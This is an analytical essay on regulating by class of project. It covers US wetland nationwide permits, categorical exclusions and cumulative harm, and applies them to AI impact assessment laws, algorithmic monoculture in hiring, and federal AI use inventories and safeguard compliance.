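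Suppose a builder wants to fill a third of an acre of wetland for a small group of houses. The nationwide permit for residential developments allows the loss of up to half an acre. The builder sends a notice to the local Corps district, where an engineer checks the project against the permit and its 32 general conditions. These cover matters such as spawning areas, erosion and historic buildings. The engineer can forbid work at certain times of year or require the builder to pay for restoring wetlands elsewhere. If the harm would still be more than minimal, the engineer can require an individual permit.

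If the district doesn't reply within 45 days of receiving a complete notice, the builder can usually start work. In some cases, including many projects that might affect endangered species or historic properties, the builder must wait for written approval. Some other nationwide permits require no notice. People who use one must follow its conditions, but the Corps may never learn that they used it.

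The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026) renewed 56 permits, added one for projects that help fish pass barriers, and let a fish farming permit lapse. This latest set took effect on 15 March 2026 and expires on 15 March 2031. People who had started work under the old permits, or had signed contracts to do so, got one more year to finish.

### How much time a class saves

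*The Economics of Environmental Regulation by Licensing* (Sunding and Zilberman, 2002) compares applicants' experiences under the two kinds of wetland permit. The Corps publishes its own processing times.

| | Individual permit | Nationwide permit |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's total time (Sunding and Zilberman) | 788 days | 313 days |
| Applicant's cost (Sunding and Zilberman) | $271,596 | $28,915 |
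| Corps' average processing time, fiscal year 2024 | 253 days | 55 days |

The costs exclude design changes and any wetland restoration required of the applicant. Of the 788 days, applicants spent 383 preparing their applications and 405 waiting for an answer. The Corps put the average wait at 127 days. Sunding (2005), in *Response to "Environmental Regulations and the Housing Market"*, blames most of the discrepancy on what he calls the "completion game", in which months or years can pass before the Corps accepts that an application is complete and starts counting. If the Corps still counts this way, its 2024 figures also understate the wait.

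Neither comparison measures what a project saves by switching to a nationwide permit, because the projects differ. General permits are only for work with minimal impact, and anything more harmful needs an individual permit (Sunding, *An Opening for Meaningful Reform?*, 2003). Suppose that, because they are simple, the projects now using nationwide permits would have taken 150 days each in the individual process. Each would then save 95 days, less than half the 198-day gap between the Corps' averages.

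The Forest Service's exclusions have the same problem. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, looked at about 3,000 of the service's vegetation management projects from 2003 to 2005. The service had approved 72% of them under exclusions, but those projects covered less than half of the acreage.

A bias in the other direction comes from the Corps' 55-day average, which covers only projects that sent in a notice. Work that needs no notice takes none of the Corps' time, so leaving it out makes nationwide permits look slower than they are. Researchers could compare projects just below the half-acre limit with projects just above it, but some of those below will be larger projects that developers shrank to qualify. Still, the savings are probably large for small, routine projects, since they avoid an entire study.

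Much less evidence exists on what happens to wetlands under general permits. The closest is Aronoff and Rafey's (2023) study of a market in Florida where developers who destroy wetlands pay other landowners to restore wetlands elsewhere. Compared with conserving the original wetlands, trading produced $2.4 billion in net private gains between 1995 and 2020. It also led to new flood damage, because a restored wetland in one place does not protect homes in another. A tax that varied with local flood risk would have prevented $1.6 billion of the damage and preserved more than two-thirds of the gains. The study does not compare general permits with individual ones, but its findings are a reason to doubt any rule that treats an acre of wetland as equally valuable everywhere.

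### Approving forest work before choosing sites

The Forest Service sometimes approves a total amount of logging or burning across a large area, sets rules for which treatment suits which conditions, and chooses the sites later. This is called condition-based management. Its supporters argue that fires, storms and beetles change a forest so quickly that a detailed map may be out of date before crews arrive.

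Brown, Evans, André and colleagues (2022) call the practice unlawful in *Request for CEQ-Issued Guidance and/or Regulatory Change*, a petition from environmental lawyers and campaigners. They argue that the public can't comment usefully on logging without knowing where it will happen. Their best evidence comes from 68 projects that the Forest Service had chosen as typical of its environmental assessments. The service changed 40 of them after preparing an assessment, 33 at least partly because of public comments. Together the projects shrank by about a fifth in area, and some gained protections for old trees or rare species.

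Brown and colleagues were campaigning against the practice, and a change to a project is not always an improvement. The Forest Service had used the 68 projects to support new categorical exclusions because every one ended in a finding of no significant impact. But if review changed most of the projects, some may have been harmless only because they were reviewed, and an exclusion would remove that review.

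Scarlett's guidance partly deals with this. If past projects were harmless because of a protective measure, such as a seasonal ban on work, the agency should write that measure into the exclusion. That is harder when the protection depended on someone knowing a particular piece of forest. In two projects in the Cherokee National Forest, 174 of the 613 acres proposed for commercial logging turned out to be old growth, which is extremely rare in the southern Appalachians. An exclusion could ban logging in old growth, but someone would still have to recognise which acres were old growth.

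Courts have ruled both ways on condition-based management. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a forest project in Colorado that did not specify the exact sites, because the Forest Service had assessed the worst case for the threatened Canada lynx. In 2020 a court in Alaska ruled against a project in the Tongass National Forest. The Forest Service had said how many acres might be logged but not where, so readers could not meaningfully compare the alternatives.

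Both sides could accept a test of whether the harm depends on the site. Brown and colleagues agree that an agency may exclude work that would cause no significant harm wherever and whenever it took place. Clearing brush beside existing roads might qualify, but building new roads through old forest would not.

### How classes fail

In 2009 the agency then in charge of offshore drilling used a categorical exclusion to approve BP's plan for exploratory drilling at the Macondo site in the Gulf of Mexico. The well blew out the next year, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. The Council on Environmental Quality later found that the agency had created its exclusions for such plans in 1981 and 1986, before deepwater drilling was widespread. The exclusions had come to cover much riskier work than the agency had considered when it wrote them.

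Staff can also put projects in a class where they don't belong. In 2005 Congress created exclusions for some oil and gas drilling on federal land, including new wells at sites drilled within the past five years. The Bureau of Land Management used these exclusions for about 6,100 drilling permits between fiscal years 2006 and 2008, more than a quarter of those it approved. In a 2009 audit, GAO found that the bureau had often broken the law or its own guidance. In some cases, companies drilled new wells after the five-year limit had passed.

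Agencies approved other classes without enough evidence. In 2007 an appeals court struck down a Forest Service exclusion for thinning up to 1,000 acres of forest and burning up to 4,500. The service had not properly considered the combined effect of the projects the exclusion would allow, and it had decided to create the exclusion before collecting the data meant to justify it. In 2019 a court in Washington State ruled against the nationwide permit for shellfish farms there because the Corps had not shown that the harm would be minimal.

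A single legal error can affect every project in a class. In April 2020 a judge in Montana threw out the nationwide permit for pipelines and utility lines because the Corps had not consulted wildlife agencies about endangered species. The case concerned the Keystone XL oil pipeline, but the first order also covered electricity and broadband lines. The judge narrowed the order to new oil and gas pipelines in May, and in July the Supreme Court let the permit apply again to everything except Keystone XL. The Corps has since split the permit into three, for oil and gas, for electricity and telecommunications, and for water and other substances. The Corps also now states that a ruling against one nationwide permit should leave the others in force. Sive, Paget & Riesel's *Army Corps Reissues and Modifies Nationwide Permits, Adding One New Permit* (2026) warns that the current set may face new legal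 challenges over endangered species.

Size limits encourage developers to change their projects. A builder who cuts the loss of wetland from 0.6 acres to 0.49 to qualify for a nationwide permit saves time and destroys less wetland. The Corps presents this incentive as one of the main benefits of its permits. Splitting a project on paper to stay under the limit does not reduce the loss. The standard conditions forbid a developer from using the same permit twice for one project, but the Corps treats each crossing of a separate and distant stream or wetland as its own project. In 2015 an appeals court allowed the Corps to approve an oil pipeline with roughly 2,000 crossings in this way. At half an acre each, 2,000 crossings could destroy 1,000 acres, although companies usually refill pipeline trenches, so the permanent loss is much smaller.

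An agency can let a programmatic study go out of date without breaking any rule. The Bureau of Land Management's main study of its national coal-leasing programme dates from 1979, long before agencies routinely considered climate change. Environmental groups sued to make the bureau update it, but in 2018 an appeals court held that NEPA did not require an update. The five-year check that Congress added in 2023 partly addresses this problem.

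### The 2026 permitting law

BAAJA, the new permitting law, affects all three kinds of class-based review. The bill entered the Senate on 30 September and cleared Congress on 1 December. *Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions* (Gearino and Lavelle, 2026) reports that clean energy and fossil fuel advocates both supported it, while many environmental groups warned of disaster.

The bill as introduced had separate sections on programmatic documents, borrowing other agencies' exclusions, and permits for filling wetlands. It also expanded the definition of a categorical exclusion to include any class of actions that Congress has deemed harmless by statute. Unlike an agency, Congress does not have to put its evidence in writing when it creates an exclusion. Congress created the 2005 drilling exclusions by statute, and GAO's audit of them is a reason to watch closely how agencies apply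 any new statutory exclusions.

Bookbinder expected the bill to increase the use of exclusions, but objected most strongly to its provisions on "project certainty". He read them as barring the government from ever making a project's permit terms more protective, even if circumstances changed. Supporters saw the same provisions as a strength. ClearPath Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026) praises the bill because it "guarantees that a permit holds once it's granted".

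Bookbinder wrote on 30 October, before the sponsors released an amended version on 7 November, so his criticism may not fit the final law in every detail. The disagreement matters particularly for class-based permits because an agency that approves projects after a short check needs a way to correct its mistakes. Under the Corps' existing rules, district engineers can suspend or revoke a nationwide permit for a single project. But a developer can't easily borrow money to build something if the government might withdraw permission halfway through.

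### What worked

The history of Nationwide Permit 26 suggests that a class works better when it covers similar activities with small impacts. The permit covered filling in small headwater streams and isolated wetlands for any purpose. From 1984 it allowed the loss of up to ten acres, so a farm pond and a shopping centre could fall into the same class. The Corps cut the limit to three acres when it renewed the permit in 1996. In 2000 it replaced the permit with several others for particular activities, most with a limit of half an acre.

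The new permits grouped similar projects. The Park Service's exclusion for invasive species seems sound for the same reason, since crews repeat the same few methods hundreds of times and can learn from the results. The Energy Department's new exclusion for advanced nuclear reactors is harder to defend because the reactors vary in design and have little operating history, and the department had used the exclusion only five times by June 2026.

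A half-acre limit is also clear. It is somewhat arbitrary, but a builder can measure it and an inspector can check it later. A vaguer limit, such as "minor" losses, would leave each district to decide which projects qualify.

Even a clearly defined permit class will include some projects that don't belong in it, so staff need to be able to send them to a full review. The Corps' engineers can do this, but in a short-staffed district the 45 days may run out before anyone has looked properly at the notice, and the builder of an unsuitable project may then be free to start. Requiring a written reply would be safer but slower, so the Corps requires one only for the more sensitive projects.

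The Corps had to reconsider Permit 26 because nationwide permits expire. Categorical exclusions have no expiry date, though CEQ's 2010 guidance encouraged agencies to review them at least every seven years. Scarlett's guidance, which replaced it, sets no schedule. On a seven-year cycle, the 1986 offshore drilling exclusion would have been due for review three times before the agency used it for Macondo.

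## Studies of cumulative burden and cumulative harm

Researchers use "cumulative" to describe two problems that they study separately. Cumulative burden is the combined cost of many requirements, each of which may look small alone. For example, a builder who fills half an acre of wetland may need a nationwide permit, a drainage plan, a species survey and zoning approval, which may be expensive together even if each is cheap. Cumulative harm is the combined effect of many approved projects or systems, which no single review examines. For example, fifty builders may each fill half an acre of the same wetland.

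### Adding up the rules

The best-known estimate of cumulative burden comes from *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (2016) by Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto. It was published by the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours less regulation. They used RegData, a database that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules and estimates which industries each rule affects. They fitted a model of investment and growth to 22 industries from 1977 to 2012, then simulated an economy in which regulation had stayed at its 1980 level. By 2012 the simulated economy was nearly 25% larger than the real one, a difference of about $4 trillion.

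This method can pick up a cost that official estimates for single rules leave out. A company that spends money on compliance may invest less in new products, and the loss compounds over the years. But the estimate depends on a crude measure of regulation, in which a "must" that requires a power station to install expensive filters counts the same as one that requires it to file a form. The Center for Progressive Reform, which supports stronger regulation, argues in *New Study Brings 'Trickle Down' Illogic to Regulatory 'Costs' Estimates* that such counts systematically overstate the effect of rules. It also objects that the study ignores benefits. That omission matters a great deal in judging whether the rules were worth having, since an avoided death barely registers in GDP.

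Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018) used the same database to test whether regulation explains why Americans start fewer companies than they used to, and found little or no effect. Their result makes an effect as large as the $4 trillion figure harder to believe, but doesn't refute it, because they measured something different. The Regulatory Review's *Improving How We Measure Cumulative Regulatory Impact* argues that counts of rules, pages or words can show a trend, but not whether 1,000 new regulations in a year is too many. The number of AI bills in state legislatures is a poor measure of burden for the same reason.

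### Who pays a fixed cost

Trebbi and Zhang (2022), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured burden as the share of an employer's wage bill that goes to compliance work, which they estimated from data on what people in each occupation do. The average was 1.34%.

Trebbi and Zhang found that the share of wages spent on compliance peaked at firms with around 500 employees, even though a fixed cost should weigh most heavily on the smallest firms, which have the fewest staff to spread it over. In the journal version, they put the share about 47% higher there than at the smallest firms. It was also 18% higher than at large firms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* (2024). Many laws exempt small firms, and regulators may enforce the rest less strictly against them. A firm with 500 employees is too big for the exemptions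 but has far fewer people than a large firm to spread fixed costs over. Wages exclude fees to outside lawyers, whom small firms may rely on more, so the true gap between small and medium-sized firms could be narrower.

### One study, 43 ethics boards

Medical research provides a clearer case of duplicated review. An institutional review board checks that a study treats its participants ethically, and each American hospital taking part in a study used to send it to its own board. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) described seeking approval for one low-risk study at 43 clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too dangerous. Approval took between 52 and 798 days. The researchers spent about 4,680 hours on the process, or 109 hours per clinic.

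Most of that effort did little for participants. Three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, but only 12% asked for a change to the procedure or substance of the study. The rest mainly wanted different wording in the consent form. Two boards insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants.

Since 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required a single review board for most of the multi-site studies it funds, and a wider federal rule followed in 2020. Patient groups mostly supported the NIH policy, while many universities liked the goal but wanted the use of a single board to remain voluntary, according to the Federal Register (2016). An advisory committee to the federal health department (HHS) doubted that board review caused much of the delay in starting studies. It also warned that gains in one place could create substantial costs in another.

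The best early estimate of the savings partly supports the committee. Wagner, Murray and colleagues (2010) compared cancer centres that used a central board with centres that used their own. The central board saved 34 days, six hours of research staff time and $717 for each initial review. However, it cost $161,000 a month to run, about $55,000 more than it saved. It would have needed about 225 initial reviews a month to break even on those alone. The centres had chosen whether to join, so those that did may already have been more efficient. Wagner and colleagues did not compare the quality of the reviews, because they found no standard definition of it.

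### Forty uses of one chatbot

Suppose a property company with 300 employees uses one general chatbot for forty tasks. The law requires an assessment of each use that strongly influences a decision about someone's job, home or credit. Thirty-two of the tasks, such as summarising meetings, don't need an assessment, though someone has to confirm this. The other eight include ranking job applicants, screening tenants and proposing repayment plans for people behind on their rent.

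In a hypothetical case, checking each task takes an hour and each assessment takes 40 hours, with 25 spent on the chatbot itself and 15 on the particular use.

| Approach | Hours in the first year |
|---|---|
| Assess all forty tasks separately | 1,600 |
| Check all forty, assess eight separately | 360 |
| Check all forty, assess the chatbot once and the eight uses separately | 185 |

Suppose the company takes the middle approach. If the vendor replaces the underlying model twice a year and each replacement requires ten more hours per use, that adds 160 hours. If four other states want the same information in a different form, at five hours per use, that adds another 160. The total is now 680 hours, although no single document took more than 40.

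The company's 300 full-time employees work about 600,000 hours a year, so the assessments take 0.11% of its time. At average wages, this would add about a twelfth to the compliance costs that Trebbi and Zhang found. The burden would be much heavier for a company with 60 employees and the same eight uses, which would spend 0.57% of its time on assessments.

### Ball's objection to state assessment laws

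Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, thinks the hours are only part of the problem. In Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, he accepts that an assessment can make sense when a bank builds a model to predict who will repay a loan. The model has one purpose, its training data may reflect past discrimination, and the project is already so large that extra paperwork will hardly slow it down.

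A chatbot has no such fixed purpose. In Ball's example, a dentist asks one to help with routine forms. Within a minute it has also redesigned the office's paperwork and built a pricing model from patient records. The pricing model could affect what patients pay, so the dentist must write an assessment describing what the system is for and how the practice will use it. But the dentist can't know this without trying the system at work, which the law forbids until the assessment is done. Ball expects larger companies to respond by centralising decisions about AI, monitoring how staff use it and keeping outdated plans to avoid new paperwork. Ball proposes exempting general-purpose models completely and limiting the laws to intentional discrimination.

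One reader replied below the article that a dentist who overhauls a business on the advice of a system nobody understands is being irresponsible, with or without a law. Andrew Selbst defends impact assessments more fully in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He argues that an assessment makes a company think about harm while the system is still easy to change. Even if the company does this badly, regulators can learn from the document what companies test and what they overlook.

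Colorado's AI law, Ball's main example, also limited the paperwork in some ways. It excused most organisations with fewer than 50 employees from writing assessments and let larger ones cover comparable systems in a single document. But the exemption did not apply to a firm that trained the system on its own data, so the dentist might have lost it by adopting the pricing model.

Ball is right that a company can't list a chatbot's uses before anyone has tried it. An exemption for small pilots, like the one in OMB's memo, would largely solve that problem. His example doesn't justify exempting every general-purpose model, because a chatbot that wrongly screens out a tenant does as much harm as a purpose-built model that does the same.

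### Colorado retreats and California goes ahead

Events in Colorado did not show which side was right. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court, the US Justice Department joined on xAI's side, and on 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing it, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement. The new law drops the annual impact assessments but still requires companies to disclose their use of AI in important decisions and keep records, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

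The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must issue detailed rules by the same date. Enforcement may start later, as LawFuel reports that the pause also covers the new law and lasts until two weeks after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. In *Colorado Act Legislation*, Taft expects further challenges from the federal government and industry.

California has kept risk assessments. Rules from its privacy agency took effect on 1 January 2026 and apply to businesses above certain size or data thresholds. Among other things, a business must assess the risks before it uses automated technology to make significant decisions about people's work, housing, credit, education or health care. Technology counts only if it replaces or nearly replaces human judgment. The property company could therefore avoid this trigger for its tenant screening if a manager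 really made each decision. One assessment can cover a set of similar activities, and the business must review it every three years or after a material change.

Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess activities that were already under way, and the first filings are due in April 2028. Until then, nobody will have good data on what these assessments cost or whether they change anything.

### A limit nobody set

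In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described the "tyranny of small decisions", using the example of a railway that had served Ithaca, New York. Travellers chose one trip at a time to drive or fly, until the railway stopped carrying passengers. None of them had chosen between having a railway and not having one. The ecologist William Odum applied the idea to the environment in 1982. Nearly half the coastal marsh in Connecticut and Massachusetts had disappeared between 1950 and 1970 as owners drained or filled it a few acres at a time, though nobody had planned to destroy it.

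Case-by-case review can allow cumulative harm even if every reviewer is careful. Suppose a lake can absorb 100 tonnes of phosphorus a year before algae choke it, and sixty farms each apply to release two tonnes a year. A reviewer who compares each application with the lake's capacity finds that it would use only 2% and approves it as minor. Once all sixty are approved, the lake receives 120 tonnes a year, 20 more than it can absorb.

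Cumulative effects assessment tries to prevent this by starting with the lake. The assessor decides how large an area and how long a period to consider, lists the past, present and likely future sources of phosphorus, adds them up and compares the total with what the lake can take. The assessor would therefore judge the sixtieth farm's two tonnes very differently from the first farm's, because the lake already receives phosphorus from the fifty-nine earlier farms.

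Agencies have often assessed cumulative effects badly. Cooper and Sheate (2002) read 50 British environmental statements and found that only about half mentioned cumulative effects. Fewer than one in five discussed them, nearly always without numbers. Duinker and Greig (2006) judged Canadian practice so poor that it might be doing more harm than good. Assessment is difficult partly because a company proposing a mine knows little about its neighbours' plans and cannot make them pollute less. Duinker and Greig wanted governments to assess whole regions instead of single projects. In the United States, the *Seven County* ruling has since made it easier for an agency to review only the project at hand.

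Under New Jersey's 2020 environmental justice law, a company that wants to build an incinerator, a landfill or one of several other kinds of polluting facility in certain poor or minority neighbourhoods must first study the burdens that residents already face. The state's rules list 26 such burdens, including air pollution and contaminated sites. If the facility would add to a combined burden that is already worse than elsewhere, the state must refuse a new permit unless the facility serves a compelling public interest. If the facility already exists, the state can only add conditions to its permit. Because the state compares the neighbourhood with other places, it doesn't have to find an exact safe limit for the combined burden. Such a limit would be just as hard to find for AI.

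### Refused by everyone

If many employers or lenders use the same AI model, the same people may be refused everywhere, even though each organisation's own rejection rate looks normal. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, gave this a measure. If *k* organisations reject shares *f*₁, *f*₂, …, *f*ₖ of the people who apply to them, and everyone applies to all of them, then

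*H* = (share of people whom all *k* reject) / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ).

The denominator is the share of people that all *k* organisations would reject if their decisions were independent. *H* is 1 when the actual share equals that figure, and higher when the organisations tend to reject the same people.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to three employers, each of which rejects 40% of applicants. If the employers decided independently, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of applicants would be rejected by all three.

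| How the employers choose | People whom all three reject | *H* |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 64 | 1 |
| With different models that make similar choices (assumed) | 160 | 2.5 |
| With the same model | 400 | 6.25 |

An auditor who visits one employer will find 400 rejections in all three cases. Interpreting *H* also requires knowing how many people are affected. When ten employers use one model, *H* rises to about 3,800, although the same 400 people are rejected. A high *H* also doesn't prove that the model is wrong. For example, law firms should all reject applicants who haven't qualified as lawyers.

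Sharing components doesn't always increase *H*. In experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, systems trained on the same data failed the same people more often. Systems built on the same general model only sometimes did, depending on how developers had adapted it. A shared vendor is therefore a reason to test two employers' systems for the problem, but it doesn't establish that the problem exists.

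### What happened to 3.4 million applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on how they played online games. The records cover 3.4 million people who applied for jobs at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company's models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, and employers probably did not consider most of those further.

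About 36,000 people applied for exactly four jobs, and the models rejected 10% of them for all four. If each job had rejected applicants independently at the average rate, that share would have been about 3%. The result highlighted in the abstract is that 4% of people who applied for ten jobs were rejected for all ten, but only 522 people applied for that many, so 4% is about 21 applicants. The results for people who applied for fewer jobs are much stronger evidence.

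Applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, so a poor result might affect someone's applications for most of a year. The models still differed considerably. When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs. In a simulation where applicants applied somewhat more widely than in real life, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

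For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues examined an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections there closely matched the pattern expected if each company's decisions were independent of the others'. The contrast with the pymetrics data is weaker evidence against algorithms than it seems, because the researchers designed the invented applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and competent human recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak ones. The pymetrics data contain no separate measure of ability, so they can't show how much of the repeated rejection was deserved.

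### Different models, similar choices

Buying from different vendors may not help much. On one test in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. The paper also describes an experiment in which language models ranked real CVs for up to 20 imaginary employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. With a mixture of models, about 20% got none.

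In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten models from different developers to choose between pairs of applicants. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. Choosing by coin toss would exclude about 1% of applicants. Models trained only to predict text excluded 5.6%. After post-training, which turns such models into useful assistants, they excluded 17.3%.

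Much of that increase may be harmless or even good, since post-training also made the models pay more attention to qualifications. The bias against older applicants is harder to excuse. Bone and colleagues varied the graduation date on otherwise identical profiles, and the models excluded 20.1% of the older versions and 14.5% of the younger ones. Post-training had increased this bias in eight of the ten models. The agreement between models from rival developers is striking, although these were fairly small open models reading simplified profiles, so the exact rates may not apply to commercial hiring tools.

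*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether or not the employers share a model. Once the first employer has hired its favourite, the next moves down the same list. A shared model may also be easier to check for discrimination than 90 different ones. In the CV simulation, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when employers shared a model, because the strongest candidates had several offers to choose from.

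This is a good answer for hiring at a single moment, when the number of jobs is fixed. It works less well for credit, since a bank that rejects a borrower doesn't have to lend the money to someone else. If every lender uses the same model and cut-off, more people can go without a loan. Even in hiring, it matters whether the same ten people are out of work every year or a different ten.

### Fewer reviews and someone to add them up

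The assessments Colorado abandoned would probably not have caught repeated exclusion, because each company would have examined only its own decisions. Cutting them saves work and may lose little protection against this harm. But if easier approval leads more organisations to adopt the same few models, the total harm across them will matter more, and someone has to be responsible for measuring it.

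That could take very little time compared with the time saved. If 100 property companies use the chatbot described above, assessing its shared features once instead of in every use saves each company 175 hours, or 17,500 hours in total. A regulator could spend 600 hours, about 3% of that saving, sending the same 1,000 invented tenants through all 100 screening systems and counting those whom every company refused. The regulator would need to know which companies use which model and have the power to test them.

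Combining results can also hide individual failures. Across all the pymetrics jobs, the models recommended Black applicants at about 90% of the rate for White applicants. US guidelines treat a figure below 80% as a warning sign. When Bommasani and colleagues examined the jobs one at a time, 82 of the 772 with enough data fell below 80% by a statistically significant margin. New York City's guidance on auditing hiring tools appears to let a vendor merge data from several employers, so an audit could miss the gaps in those 82 jobs.

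## Government inventories of AI in use

Adding up the effects of many AI systems first requires a list of them. US federal agencies, except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, must publish one every year under a 2020 executive order that Congress later turned into law. For 2025 they listed 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*.

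### Two growth rates for one year

Government Executive reports that the number of uses grew by 105% from 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%. The figures use different totals for 2024. Several agencies missed the deadline that year, so the first list had only about 1,700 uses, and an updated version has 2,133, according to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*. The 69% figure is the better estimate because the 105% figure compares an incomplete list with a fuller one.

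Even that rate includes many uses that weren't new. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A spokeswoman said NASA's use of AI hadn't changed much, but the agency had started listing research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The Energy Department's list grew by 330%, to 340 uses. It had also jumped in 2023, which the department attributed to clearer rules on which research counted, before shrinking again.

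| What is compared | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uses, early total for 2024 | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| All uses, later total for 2024 | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| Without NASA or the Energy Department | about 2,036 | 2,846 | about 40% |
| Uses with the higher-risk label | 351 | 445 | 27% |

The last row matters most for review load, because only uses with that label need the full set of safeguards. At 27% annual growth, the ten-reviewer office would become overloaded after 2.9 years, instead of 1.3 years at 69%. However, some of the difference between the two rates may come from agencies removing the label from uses that should have kept it.

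Much of the growth in an AI inventory can come from agencies finding AI they already had. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) listed 10 uses in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS had started at least 43 uses before August 2022 that it did not add to its internal inventory until 2023 or later. The real increase was therefore closer to threefold than twelvefold, but still large, since the IRS had started 84 of the 126 uses in the previous three years.

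Many of the 3,611 uses aren't in operation either. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tabulation of the government's data, counts 1,040 deployed uses, 440 pilots, 1,479 uses still in development or being bought, and 314 retired uses. The remaining entries have no clear stage.

### The April 2026 deadline

OMB gave agencies a year to adopt its memo's safeguards for high-impact uses of AI, including testing before launch and appeals afterwards. From 3 April 2026, agencies had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply.

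The alternative was a waiver, which the Chief AI Officer can grant only after finding that following the requirement would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate that decision and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary of its reasons.

Agencies have rarely used waivers. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* surveyed 28 agencies around the deadline and described only one waiver, at the Energy Department, which had skipped the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver.

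Agencies complied unevenly. The Labor Department said it had paused or stopped every use that did not comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs answered the safeguard questions for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to development. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security had not posted updates.

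### Blank answers

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. A use was counted if even one answer was missing, and an agency may have tested a tool without reporting the test, so the figure does not show how many uses went unreviewed.

Brookings also counted "in process" as missing if the tool was already in use. That is reasonable, because an agency that gives this answer is admitting that it deployed the tool before finishing the safeguard. A blank is harder to interpret. AI Analytics separates the two for all 445 high-impact uses:

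| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

These figures look worse than they are because they include pilots and tools still in development, while OMB requires answers only for fully deployed uses. Timing may also matter, since the VA, which has nearly half of all high-impact uses, had only just posted its answers when Brookings published its analysis on 15 April.

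To tell unreported reviews from skipped ones, an auditor would need to see the documents that a review should produce: test results, the independent reviewer's comments, and the signature of the official who accepted the risk. The auditor could randomly pick 40 deployed uses with blank answers and ask for these files. If agencies had completed the files for 30 of the 40 before launch, most of the problem would be poor reporting, although with a sample this small the true share could be from about 60% to 86%. If agencies had written most of the files only after the auditor asked, they had probably skipped the reviews.

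A general shortage of reviewers doesn't seem to explain the gaps. At 40 hours each, independent reviews of all 445 uses would take 17,800 hours, a year's work for about 11 people. Testing and monitoring take longer, but even 400 hours per use would occupy only about 111 people for a year across the government.

Individual agencies may lack the right staff. The IRS research unit told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked at least part-time on AI. The Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first inventory only in March 2026. According to GAO, SBA officials could not explain the earlier failures to publish one, and cited poor records and turnover among the staff responsible.

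### Losing the high-impact label

An agency can avoid the safeguards by deciding that a use isn't high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of the 207 that had carried the Biden administration's "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" label, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 belonged to the Justice Department, including a tool that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. Eight other uses gained the label.

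That suggests a fair amount of continuity, but 144 of the 351 uses that had the label in 2024 had no match. Agencies had retired some of these and may have renamed others. The share that lost the label was 9% if none of the 144 lost it and 50% if all of them did.

Agencies also listed 110 uses that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but that officials decided were not, about one for every four uses labeled high-impact. Agencies must report every waiver to OMB. When they reject the label, they are supposed to publish a summary, but OMB sees their reasons only if it asks. An agency that wants to avoid a safeguard therefore has good reason to dispute the label rather than seek a waiver.

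Some of the changes near the deadline look sensible. FedScoop reports that the Energy Department removed the label from two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and that the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records management system. If employees use these tools for ordinary office work, a full impact assessment for each would waste reviewers' time.

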